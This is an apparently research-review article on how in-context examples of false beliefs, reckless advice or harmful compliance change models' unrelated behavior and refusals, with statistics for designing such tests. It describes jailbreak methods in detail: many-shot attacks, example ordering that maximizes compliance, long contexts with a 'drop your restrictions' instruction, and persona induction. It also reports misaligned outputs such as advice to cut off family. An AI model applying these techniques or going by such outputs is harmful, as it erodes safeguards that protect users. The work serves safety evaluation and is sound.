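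The main test used Gemini 3.1 Pro, with ten sets of eight answers for each kind of advice. After demonstrations of risky financial advice, 30.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% after the same advice in documents. For extreme sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gaps were 30.0 and 31.6 points. All ten sets produced a gap in the same direction, but its size ranged from 11 to 41 points in finance and from 20 to 44 in sports.

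Some of the 64 questions are close to the subject of the examples, so a model could give reckless answers to them without any broader change. Liu and colleagues set aside the 29 questions that touch on money, danger, medicine, illegal acts or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35, demonstrations still led to misaligned answers 28.6% of the time in finance and 31.4% in sports, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for documents. On 35 new questions that tend to draw out bad traits, the gap between demonstrations and documents was even larger, at 51 to 68 points across four prompt layouts. One of these questions was about feeling isolated after a move abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, while after the documents it suggested learning a few basic phrases.

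Human checks support these figures. Two people labeled 320 of the finance and sports answers without knowing which version of the prompt produced them. After a third person settled their few disagreements, the human labels matched the judge's 97% of the time.

The advice in these examples is harmful, so the results so far concern emergent misalignment, not harmless altered rules. Liu and colleagues also ran a version with false beliefs, which they describe as a non-harmful comparison, citing TruthfulQA. After eight demonstrations of false beliefs, 17.2% of Gemini's answers to the 64 questions were misaligned, compared with 0.8% when the same claims appeared in documents. This difference is the best available evidence that false answers in a prompt can change unrelated behavior.

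The result for false beliefs is much less certain than the results for bad advice. Liu and colleagues used only one set of eight false beliefs and 128 answers per version, whereas each advice result comes from ten sets and 640 answers. The finance gap ranged from 11 to 41 points depending on the set, so another eight false beliefs could easily give a different figure.

### What counted as misaligned after false beliefs

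The false-belief test does not measure refusals, because its 64 questions are harmless and a model has no reason to decline them. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment in fine-tuned models leaves the handling of harmful questions "largely unaffected". If the same is true of in-context learning, Gemini could give worse answers about loneliness after reading false beliefs and still refuse to help with a weapon.

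The judge may also have marked further falsehoods as misaligned. A model that has learned to answer with popular misconceptions could do the same on other questions that invite them, and a confident medical myth might well get an alignment score below 30. Some researchers count such answers on purpose. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) lists lying about factual questions among the misaligned behaviors of a fine-tuned model, alongside praise for Nazis. Domingues and colleagues warn that misalignment rates depend on the judge and the scoring thresholds.

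Liu and colleagues do not separate new falsehoods from harmful answers. Their analysis of the 35 more distant questions covers only finance and sports, as do the main human checks. In another run of the false-belief test, GPT-5.5 scored 17.2% of answers as misaligned after demonstrations and 2.0% after documents. The result therefore doesn't depend on one judge, but both judges could treat falsehoods the same way.

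The totals are consistent with this explanation. The model answered each question twice, so the 29 questions on money, danger and similar subjects account for 58 of the 128 answers. There were 22 misaligned answers (17.2%), so all of them could have come from questions where a false answer is itself dangerous.

There are also reasons to think the effect is broader. Finance and sports advice had almost as strong an effect on the 35 distant questions as on the full set. Many of the 64 questions ask for wishes, opinions or creative writing, where a misconception is less likely to produce a very low alignment score. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) also made models broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmless false answers. The results most likely reflect both repeated falsehoods and a real change in other behavior, in unknown proportions. Researchers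 could find the proportions by scoring each answer separately for whether it is false and whether acting on it would hurt someone.

False beliefs also differ from false sums and flipped labels in ways that probably make spread more likely. Popular misconceptions fit the untruthful persona that Joshi and colleagues proposed better than false sums do. Like the patternless wrong sums in the previous section, a list of eight misconceptions doesn't follow a precise rule such as "add one", so it is stronger evidence of an unreliable speaker than consistent reversals are. The 16.4-point gap for false beliefs is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of flipped labels.

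### Behavior to continue or information to consult

The demonstrations in the main test, unlike the documents, include questions, have no heading, and end in an open slot for a reply. To find out which difference matters, Liu and colleagues put one set of financial advice into eight layouts and collected 128 answers for each.

The rate of misaligned answers depended on whether the prompt framed the examples as something to continue. The question-and-answer format had no effect by itself. When a label described the pairs as negative examples, none of Gemini's answers were misaligned, and when it described them as case reports, 0.8% were. Removing the heading from the documents made no difference either. With a log of the assistant's earlier replies, 3.9% of answers were misaligned. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate to 52.3% for the log and 68.0% for the documents,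 above the 37.5% for ordinary demonstrations.

Another experiment tested whether the instruction to continue would cause misaligned answers regardless of the text's content. The team wrote safe versions of the finance and sports texts, each within two words of the original's length, and tested every text with and without the instruction on the 35 distant questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, along with results from an earlier run that included the false beliefs and used all 64 questions.

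| Text in the prompt | Information to consult | Behavior to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 0.0% | 54.3% |
| Safe financial text | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 1.4% | 54.3% |
| Safe sports text | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False beliefs | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| Safe text for comparison | 0.0% | 0.0% |

To measure how much the two influences depend on each other, Liu and colleagues computed

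$$(\text{harmful}_{\text{continue}} - \text{harmful}_{\text{consult}}) - (\text{safe}_{\text{continue}} - \text{safe}_{\text{consult}})$$

The effect of continuation framing differed between harmful and safe text by 54.3 points for finance and 52.9 for sports, nearly the whole effect. In the earlier run, the difference was 32.0 points for false beliefs.

The last two rows of the table come closest to comparing false text with safe text in the same framing. They make it unlikely that the instruction alone, or simply having text to imitate, caused the misaligned answers. The comparison is imperfect because the safe texts in that run were about half as long. It also relies on an explicit instruction to imitate, which a list of false sums would not normally include. For ordinary demonstrations, the experiment has no version with eight true answers, so it doesn't show how much of the 17.2% was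 due to the falsehoods.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simple obedience could produce the same results. A model instructed to continue in a reckless style will give reckless answers if it obeys. This explanation is strongest for the prompts with an explicit instruction and weaker for the plain demonstrations, where the model has to infer that the user wants more of the same, even on subjects that the examples never mention.

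The team also examined the activations of gpt-oss-20B, an open model, and found a direction that marked prompts combining harmful text with continuation framing. Steering the model away from this direction reduced misaligned answers from 20.3% to 12.5% at best, but steering along random directions had similar effects. The direction therefore correlates with the behavior but doesn't appear to control it, and the mechanism remains unknown.

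### Assistant replies and tool outputs

A model may treat its own earlier replies differently from text that a tool returns. Liu and colleagues tested this with real conversation histories, in which the same bad advice appeared either as the assistant's replies or as the output of function calls. The last user message either did or did not ask the model to continue the pattern. They collected 105 answers to the 35 new questions for each combination.

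| Model and advice | Assistant replies | Assistant replies, continue | Tool outputs | Tool outputs, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Without the request to continue, neither kind of history had much effect. With it, Gemini followed both, while Grok followed the assistant's replies and almost entirely ignored the tool outputs. In one case, when asked how society should treat criminals, Grok recommended immediate execution for every crime after the assistant history, but after the tool history it declined to continue the pattern and suggested rehabilitation. The difference between the two histories in Grok was large, at 34.3 points for finance and 17.1 for sports, but not statistically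 significant after a correction for multiple tests.

All of these histories contained bad advice, so the results for false beliefs could differ. The findings still suggest that an experiment on false sums should specify who appears to have written them, because a page of false sums from a calculator tool may have less effect on some models than the same page in the assistant's own replies.

Retrieved documents are another common way for bad text to enter a prompt. Liu and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and had a search system pick eight for each question. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the finance questions and 2.6% of the sports questions. With continuation framing, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. These questions were on the same subjects as the documents. On the 64 broader questions,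 only 4.5% of Gemini's coherent answers were misaligned under continuation framing with finance documents, and the difference from neutral framing was not statistically significant after correction.

A system message that marks the text as untrusted evidence can also remove the effect in the prompts with continuation framing (described in the section on defenses).

### Which models reacted

Liu and colleagues screened six closed or very large models with a small test, then ran a larger test on some of the models that reacted. The table shows the gap between demonstrations and documents in percentage points.

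| Model | False beliefs | Risky finance | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4 | 30.0 | 128 for false beliefs, 640 for finance |
| Grok 4.1 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Gemini reacted more strongly to the financial advice, but Grok and Kimi reacted at least as strongly to the false beliefs. If the effect depended only on how harmful the examples are, the financial advice should have had the larger effect in every model. Perhaps some models generalize from false statements as readily as from reckless advice. The same pattern would appear if these models kept giving false answers and the judge marked them as misaligned.

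The zeros in the lower half of the table don't rule out a weak effect, because the test was small. If a model gave misaligned answers 6.2% of the time, as Kimi did after false beliefs, a set of 32 answers would still contain none about 13% of the time, assuming the answers are independent. At Grok's rate of 12.5%, this would happen only about 1% of the time. An effect as strong as Grok's is therefore unlikely in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5.

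Smaller open models also gave few misaligned answers. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with eight demonstrations of false beliefs, and at most 0.9% of the coherent answers were misaligned. Longer prompts, with 64 or 128 demonstrations, had no effect in the larger open models they tested. Many of these models refused to go along with the reckless advice or became incoherent. It's unclear whether the open models followed the false beliefs even on similar questions. If they didn't, their low rates are weak evidence about whether false beliefs spread to unrelated behavior.

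No comparable test seems to exist for models released since August 2026. The six models differ so much that results from one company's model are a poor guide to another's, so these figures shouldn't be applied to newer systems.

### More examples did not always mean a larger effect

The formula from Bigelow and colleagues predicts that more demonstrations of a concept make that concept more likely. In Gemini, more demonstrations of financial advice eventually made misaligned answers less common. About 40% of the coherent answers were misaligned after two, four or eight demonstrations. This fell to 27.4% after 16 and to between 7.8% and 14.1% after 32 or more, as refusals became more common.

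With false beliefs, the rate was 3.3% after two demonstrations, between 14% and 17% after 4 to 32, 9.4% after 48, and 12.7% after 64. It rose early and then stayed fairly level, with perhaps a slight decline at the end. The effect of reckless advice weakened much more, possibly because a long list of such advice makes a prompt look suspicious, while a list of misconceptions may not.

But Liu and colleagues used only one sequence of examples for each subject, so they can't tell whether the decline came from the number of examples, the length of the prompt or the particular examples they added. The results at least show that testing only one prompt length can be misleading. A researcher who tried only 64 examples would have concluded that false beliefs affect Gemini more than bad financial advice does.

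### Personas from harmless facts

Demonstrations that are true and harmless can also change unrelated answers. Berczi, Kim and colleagues showed this in a post on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. They filled prompts with questions and first-person answers based on the life of Adolf Hitler, without naming him. Each answer, such as a birthplace near the German border or a taste in music, was innocuous by itself. An AI assistant would normally reply that it has no birthplace, so the answers contradict the model's prior, but only about who is speaking.

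After about six such facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time, and after 15 it nearly always did. The rate rose along an S-shaped curve, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts. The researchers also asked five unrelated questions in separate conversations, with the same facts in the prompt, and had another model score the alignment of the answers from 0 to 100. Llama's average score fell from about 92 to about 53. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, but its score fell less. GPT-OSS 120B resisted more than the other open models they tested.

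The choice of questions probably exaggerates the drop. Three of the five are about what the model would do as ruler of the world, its views on women and men, and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Any answer in character will score badly on these. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74. None of the five questions is a harmful request, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would refuse such requests less often.

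Llama could also limit the persona to certain questions. Berczi and colleagues put tags around the biographical facts and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then identified as Hitler almost every time when the new question had tags, and stayed closer to a normal assistant when it did not. Swapping the tags reversed the effect. A model can evidently learn from its prompt where a change applies, at least when a visible marker shows the difference. The visible difference between a sum and a weapon request is also a marker of this kind.

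The experiment may show little more than role-play. When a reader tried a version of it, Llama's replies included remarks that the questions seemed to describe a particular person. The researchers answered that they had seen the same thing and that personas induced through in-context learning are largely role-play. They still consider this a form of persona selection, but one in which the model may recognize that it is playing a character.

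Later work on the model's internal representations supports that view. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used the same method with up to 32 facts for each of 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. They applied it to false claims the person would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, and to similar false claims the person would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the facts made the claims the person would have believed look slightly less false than the others. The effect was about half as large as that of a direct description of the character, and the model still represented both kinds of claim as false. The classifier may partly track how plausible a statement sounds, so this is not a direct measure of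 belief.

The distinction between acting and believing may not matter much for refusals. A model that writes working weapon instructions in character has still provided them. The distinction matters more for predicting how far a change in behavior will spread, because a model that recognizes it is playing a role can drop the role when the subject changes.

These experiments also show that harmless examples don't always have broad effects. When Berczi and colleagues used up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, from sets that had changed models' behavior in fine-tuning, they found essentially no change of persona. They conclude that facts must point to a coherent character that is common in the training data to change the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise found that neutral facts, or facts shuffled from several people's lives, did not reproduce the changes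 they saw in the classifier's scores. False sums don't describe anyone in particular, so if this explanation is right, they should have little effect on a model's other answers. The main reason to doubt this is the false-belief result for Gemini, where eight misconceptions changed the answers without a biography to tie them together.

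## Separating altered rules from harmful examples and long prompts

If a model's refusals weaken after a page of false sums, the cause could be the altered arithmetic, the page's length or its run of compliant answers. Researchers have measured how refusals change after examples of harmful compliance, after ordinary helpful answers and after long stretches of irrelevant text. None of these prompts contains a harmless altered rule, so the results are not direct evidence of spread. But they show how much refusals can change for other reasons, which a direct test has to control for.

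### Many harmful examples and the power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, gave models a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, followed by a new harmful request. Claude 2.0, then a leading model, did not comply after five examples but complied consistently after 256. Its harmful compliance was still rising in the longest prompts tested, at nearly 70,000 tokens. This is override because the examples alter the refusal behavior itself.

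The effect grew with the number of examples *n* along a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and reaches zero when it is certain. *C* sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the examples take effect, and *K* is the part that remains however many examples are added. With invented values of *C* = 10, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, the typical probability of the harmful answer is 0.005% after one example, 0.7% after 4, 8% after 16, 29% after 64 and 54% after 256. Every fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the left side, so there is no threshold at which they begin to work.

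Ordinary in-context learning follows the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues found it on six sets of questions unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic and common sense, and concluded that related mechanisms probably produce both curves. One possible explanation is Bayesian, with each example adding evidence. The shape of the curve is weak evidence for related mechanisms, because they also found two distinct mechanisms in a simplified transformer that produce power laws. They mention a 2023 finding by Freeman and colleagues that learning from many incorrect facts behaves differently, so the power law may not hold for false sums.

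Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same level of harmful compliance. Ordinary supervised and reinforcement training on dialogues raised *C* but did not lower α. The trained models started out less likely to give a harmful answer, but they learned from the examples as fast as before.

When the final request was about deception and all the examples were about discrimination, the examples did not get the model to comply. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. Compliance on one harmful subject therefore carried over to another only when the examples were varied. If even harmful examples have such a narrow effect, a page of false sums should affect safety behavior even less. This argument may not hold for a prompt that alters many unrelated rules at once, with false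 sums, flipped labels and wrong capitals, because its examples would be varied too. Nobody seems to have compared such a prompt with one that alters a single rule.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Anil and colleagues' examples are harmful, but they also show an assistant complying again and again, as any list of answered questions does. Dai and Patel separated these two properties by mixing both kinds of example in one prompt. Let *N<sub>h</sub>* be the number of harmful requests with helpful answers and *N<sub>b</sub>* the number of benign ones. Dai and Patel tested three hypotheses about what determines *P*, the probability that the model complies with a new harmful request:

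- Total count, *P* = *f*(*N<sub>b</sub>* + *N<sub>h</sub>*): the examples teach the model that the assistant complies, whatever the request.
- Harmful count, *P* = *f*(*N<sub>h</sub>*): the model answers benign requests anyway, so examples of this tell it nothing new.
- Joint count, *P* = *f*(*N<sub>b</sub>*, *N<sub>h</sub>*): both kinds matter, and benign examples can either raise compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

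If the first hypothesis is correct, any long list of answered questions weakens refusals, whether the answers are true or false, so weaker refusals after a prompt with altered rules would not be enough to show that the rules caused the change.

Dai and Patel presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, with the benign ones first. A copy of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed answered both the benign and the harmful requests, so the answers shouldn't differ much in style. The test set had 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, and each appeared twice, with a different random draw of examples each time. A second model, WildGuard, judged whether each reply was a refusal.

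At each prompt length from 4 to 128 examples, the researchers varied the share of harmful examples from none to all. If only the total number of examples mattered, compliance would have stayed flat at each length. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, it generally rose with the harmful share, and a statistical test rejected the total-count hypothesis at every length. The examples had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B. For that model, the test rejected the hypothesis mainly at longer prompt lengths, and never with one of the three sources of benign examples. All three hypotheses are compatible with a model that is unaffected by its examples, so such a model can't help distinguish between them.

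To decide between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of benign ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

If benign examples don't affect compliance, β<sub>2</sub> is zero. The last column of the table converts β<sub>2</sub> into the factor by which 31 benign examples multiply the odds of compliance, assuming natural logarithms.

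| Model | Harmful compliance with no examples | β<sub>2</sub> | Change in odds from 31 benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

In Gemma, a harmful compliance rate of 50% after harmful examples alone would fall to about 33% with 31 benign examples added. The model refuses more even though the prompt is longer and contains more compliant answers. The benign examples came first, so the harmful ones stayed just as close to the final request. In Llama, harmful compliance was 10.5 points lower with 48 benign and 16 harmful examples than with no examples.

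The small positive effect in GPT-OSS-20B is less certain. The calculation behind its p-value of 0.011 treats about 42,000 replies as independent, although they come from the same 1,404 requests. This can make a p-value too small or too large, depending on how the replies vary. The effects in Llama and Gemma are far too strong for this to matter.

Dai and Patel suggest that benign examples lead Llama and Gemma to act like a "helpful and harmless" assistant, which also refuses harmful requests. They did not test this explanation, but they ruled out some simpler ones. Their main benign examples were everyday chat requests. The trends were the same with harmless requests that sound alarming and with harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, such as instructions for building a PC instead of a bomb. The rewrites were close to the originals in wording and length, so neither the subject nor the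 length of the benign examples explains the results. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also describes benign examples as evidence against harmful behavior. But it describes safe examples as "refusal-style" responses, and it is less surprising that examples of refusing lead to more refusals.

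These findings make an empty prompt a poor comparison for a page of false sums. Suppose that in Llama the run of helpful answers lowers harmful compliance by five points while the falsehood raises it by five. Compliance would be the same as with an empty prompt, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the false sums had not affected safety behavior. A page of true sums has the same run of helpful answers, so comparing the two pages would show the five-point rise caused by the falsehood.

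### Order, format and training stage

With 32 benign and 32 harmful examples, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came at the beginning or in the middle. The highest and lowest rates differed by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS-20B, compliance again barely changed. This order effect matches Kossen and colleagues' result for flipped labels, so an altered rule probably has the most influence right after the last example.

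Dai and Patel also tested whether models copy a harmless pattern from the examples without becoming more compliant. They began every example answer with the word "Answer:" and checked whether the reply to the harmful request began that way too. Llama copied the opening in 86.9% of its refusals. In this case at least, the model could learn a new pattern from the prompt and still refuse. But the opening word doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training, so it is not an altered rule.

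Gemma behaved differently. When the example answers opened with a phrase that signals willingness to help, Gemma copied the phrase in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals. Gemma's refusals seem to replace the whole reply, including anything the model learned from the examples. In a test of spread, researchers therefore can't tell from a refusal whether the model had learned the altered rule, and have to check that with a separate question.

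The clearest sign that harmless examples can weaken refusals comes from an unfinished model. The developers of OLMo publish copies from several stages of training, and Dai and Patel repeated the regression on three of them:

| OLMo-3.1-32B after | β<sub>2</sub> | Effect of benign examples on harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | Increase |
| Preference optimization | −0.011 | None detected |
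| Reinforcement learning (final model) | −0.012 | None detected |

After supervised fine-tuning, 31 benign examples multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. This effect disappeared after preference optimization. The last training stage lowered harmful compliance overall but did not change how the benign examples affected it. Anil and colleagues had found that training changes a model's initial tendency to comply more than how fast it learns from harmful examples. In OLMo, training also changed which kinds of examples increased compliance.

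The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal pairs in the preference data, and it covers only one family of models. All these prompts also included at least eight harmful examples, so the regression doesn't show whether the benign examples would have weakened refusals by themselves.

### Long prompts without harmful content

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that a prompt's length matters much more than its content, which appears to contradict Dai and Patel's later study. They tested Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The prompts contained harmful questions with answers (on one subject or several), harmless questions with answers, a mixture of the two, essays, or meaningless placeholder text. The subject of the harmful examples made no consistent difference. In the Llama models, harmless examples often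 led to more harmful compliance than harmful ones.

Llama-3.1-8B, which Dai and Patel also tested, complied with 2% of the harmful requests after no examples, 22% after eight harmless examples and none after eight harmful ones. With essays in place of examples, its rate reached 44% at a medium length and fell to zero at the longest. So length had a strong effect, but its direction varied. Kim and colleagues describe models as vulnerable at short lengths, with compliance then declining and often rebounding near the maximum length. With harmless examples, Llama-3.1-8B did not rebound. Its rate at the longest length was 2% again, while that of Qwen2.5-7B climbed to 71%.

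Every prompt with harmless examples or plain text opened with an instruction urging the model to drop its restrictions. Kim and colleagues also tested an ordinary instruction, but only with harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B never complied with more than 2% of the requests under the ordinary instruction. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B complied with at most 10% except on the longest prompts, where they reached 78% and 92%. The experiments therefore show that harmless text can make a hostile instruction more effective, but not that it weakens refusals without such an instruction.

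Kim and colleagues also used a small sample of 50 requests, chosen because several models had refused them, and ran each prompt with five orderings of the examples. The spread they report across orderings is often zero, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 50 requests. After two examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 20% of the requests in the harmless version and 10% in the harmful one. If the two versions had used different requests, that 10-point difference would have had a margin of error of about 14 points.

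### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between models can't fully explain the conflict, because Dai and Patel found that benign examples lowered harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B, while Kim and colleagues found that they raised it in the same model. Prompt length doesn't explain it either. Kim and colleagues saw benign examples raise compliance in prompts far shorter than Dai and Patel's longest, which had 128 examples of up to 2,000 characters each, or very roughly 64,000 tokens in total.

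The starting rates are a more plausible explanation. Dai and Patel's requests included many that Llama would answer without any examples, so its rate of 33.8% had room to fall. Kim and colleagues started at 2%, where a reduction would be hard to detect. The comparisons also differ. The regression measures the effect of adding benign examples to a prompt that already contains harmful ones, while Kim and colleagues used only benign examples.

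The hostile instruction, which tells the model to drop all restrictions, probably matters most. With an ordinary prompt, a run of helpful answers may reinforce the model's usual role, including its refusals. After a hostile instruction, the same answers could look like those of an assistant complying with it. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would be easy to test with four prompts on the same model and requests: an ordinary or a hostile instruction, each with and without harmless examples.

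In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), a long harmless context raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance from 23.7% to 58.8%, so the rate can rise even when it doesn't start low.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found that lengthening a prompt can raise or lower a model's refusal rate, depending on the model. They gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of unrelated text. When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at the longest length. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, though the paper gives the final rate as about 10% in one place and about half the original in another. GPT-5's refusal rate was high and did not fall.

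The agents also got worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on these dropped from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. A model that has lost track of its task may refuse it for that reason alone. Refusal rates after a very long prompt are hard to interpret unless researchers also test whether the model can still do ordinary tasks.

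### Controls for a direct test

A test of spread can avoid most of these problems by reusing the same examples with different labels. Researchers could take a set of film reviews and write one prompt with the correct labels, one with the labels flipped, and one with the correct labels shuffled at random. If half of the reviews are positive, all three prompts contain the same reviews and the same number of each label. They also have the same length and format, and all show an assistant that answers every time. Researchers would then add the same harmful requests after each prompt, and also send those requests with no examples before them.

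| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Correct labels and no examples | Length, format and a run of compliant answers |
| Flipped and correct labels | A consistent altered rule |
| Random and correct labels | Errors that follow no rule |
| Flipped and random labels | Whether the errors follow a rule, and how many there are |

Comparing flipped labels with correct ones measures spread, and random labels help explain it. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used random labels in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* to separate two effects of examples. A model can recognize a familiar task from the texts and the set of labels, and it can learn which label goes with which text. Random labels allow only task recognition. In tests on 16 datasets, models given random labels still did better than guessing, but neither larger models nor more examples improved the results further.

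If the model refused less often after random labels than after flipped ones, that would support the idea that errors without a pattern make the assistant seem unreliable. If it refused less often after flipped labels, it might have learned to reverse its usual answers and applied that to refusals too. If refusal rates were the same after all three kinds of label but different after no examples, that would point to the prompt's length or the run of compliant answers as the cause.

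With two labels, shuffling leaves about half of them correct, so a prompt with shuffled labels contains fewer errors than one with flipped labels. Sums avoid this problem because every answer can be wrong in both prompts. The answers can all be one too high in one prompt and wrong with no pattern in the other. Another version with made-up labels would show whether learning any new rule has the same effect.

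The researchers also have to confirm that the model learned the altered rule, by giving it new reviews or sums after the same prompts in separate conversations. Recent models can still be slow to learn such a rule. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) used prompts to teach models to name two kinds of disturbance in their own activations. The models also learned the names when they were swapped, but less well or more slowly.

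The altered rule would be most likely to have an effect if the harmful request came directly after the last example. A second version could insert the same neutral conversation between the examples and the request in every condition to test whether the effect lasts. The set of requests should include some that the model occasionally answers, since a rate near 0% or 100% can change noticeably in only one direction.

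### How many requests are enough

Suppose a model refuses 92% of 400 harmful requests after correct labels and 88% of another 400 after flipped ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for judging such a difference. For refusal rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> on *n* independent requests each, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08 + 0.88 \times 0.12}{400}} \approx 0.021$$

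Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.1 points. The difference is 4 points, so the data are just compatible with no effect. With 2,808 independent requests in each condition, the margin shrinks to 1.6 points and the same difference is clearly different from zero.

Dai and Patel have 2,808 replies per condition, two for each of 1,404 requests. If both replies to a request always agreed, the second would add no information, and the margin would be 2.2 points. The true margin is between 1.6 and 2.2 points. Miller advises averaging the replies to each request and then calculating the standard error from those averages.

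Using the same requests in both conditions helps more. Some requests are easy to refuse and others are borderline, and in an unpaired test this variation adds noise. In a paired test, only the requests on which the model changes its behavior matter. Let *b* be the number that it refuses after correct labels and answers after flipped ones, and *c* the number that change the other way. The difference is *d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of

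$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n - d^2}{n}}$$

If 24 of the 400 requests change from refusal to compliance and 8 change back, the refusal rates are still 92% and 88%, but the margin falls from 4.1 to 2.7 points, giving a decrease of between 1.3 and 6.7 points. If the replies in the two conditions were unrelated, about 44 requests would change one way and 28 the other, and the margin would be 4.1 points again. Pairing therefore reduces the margin more when the model treats the same request more similarly in both conditions.

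Detecting small effects requires many more requests. If 8% of requests change in either direction, as in this example, a paired test requires about 3,100 requests for a margin of error of one percentage point. An 80% chance of detecting a true one-point effect requires about 6,300. For three or more conditions on the same requests, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method with repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether any of the conditions differ.

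The examples need to vary too. If all 400 requests follow the same 16 flipped reviews, the result may be due to those particular reviews, even if the margin of error is small. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the effect of bad financial advice varied widely from one set of answers to another. Drawing a new set of reviews for each request, and using that set in every condition with only the labels changed, would avoid relying on a single set while keeping the comparison paired.

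*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adds two checks from other measurement sciences. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Here, researchers would run the correct-label prompts twice and count how many requests get a different result by chance. The second is to report how large an effect a test could have missed when it finds none.

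In Kaplan's own fine-tuning experiments, a model trained on medical advice behaved almost normally until 90% of the advice was harmful, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If in-context learning works similarly, a test that leaves reasoning on could miss a change that appears when an operator turns it off to save money.

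A finding of no difference also has a margin of error. If 16 of the 400 requests changed from refusal to compliance after flipped labels and 16 changed the other way, the measured effect would be zero, plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. The flipped labels could still be causing the model to refuse two fewer of every hundred harmful requests.

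## What training on harmless false answers does to safety

Researchers have fine-tuned models on wrong answers to harmless questions and then checked their behavior on unrelated questions. These studies are a useful comparison because they vary how false the answers are and compare them with true ones, which the prompt experiments mostly do not. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the results do not show what false answers in a prompt would do.

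### Five degrees of wrong answers

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues published the most detailed of these studies in November 2026. They told a model to give wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then to rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong every answer was, and the team sorted the answers into five levels. The table shows examples that Qwen2.5-7B wrote.

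| Level | What is 90% of half of 240? | Where is the Eiffel Tower? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 108 | Paris |
| 1 (mildest) | 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | 324 | London |
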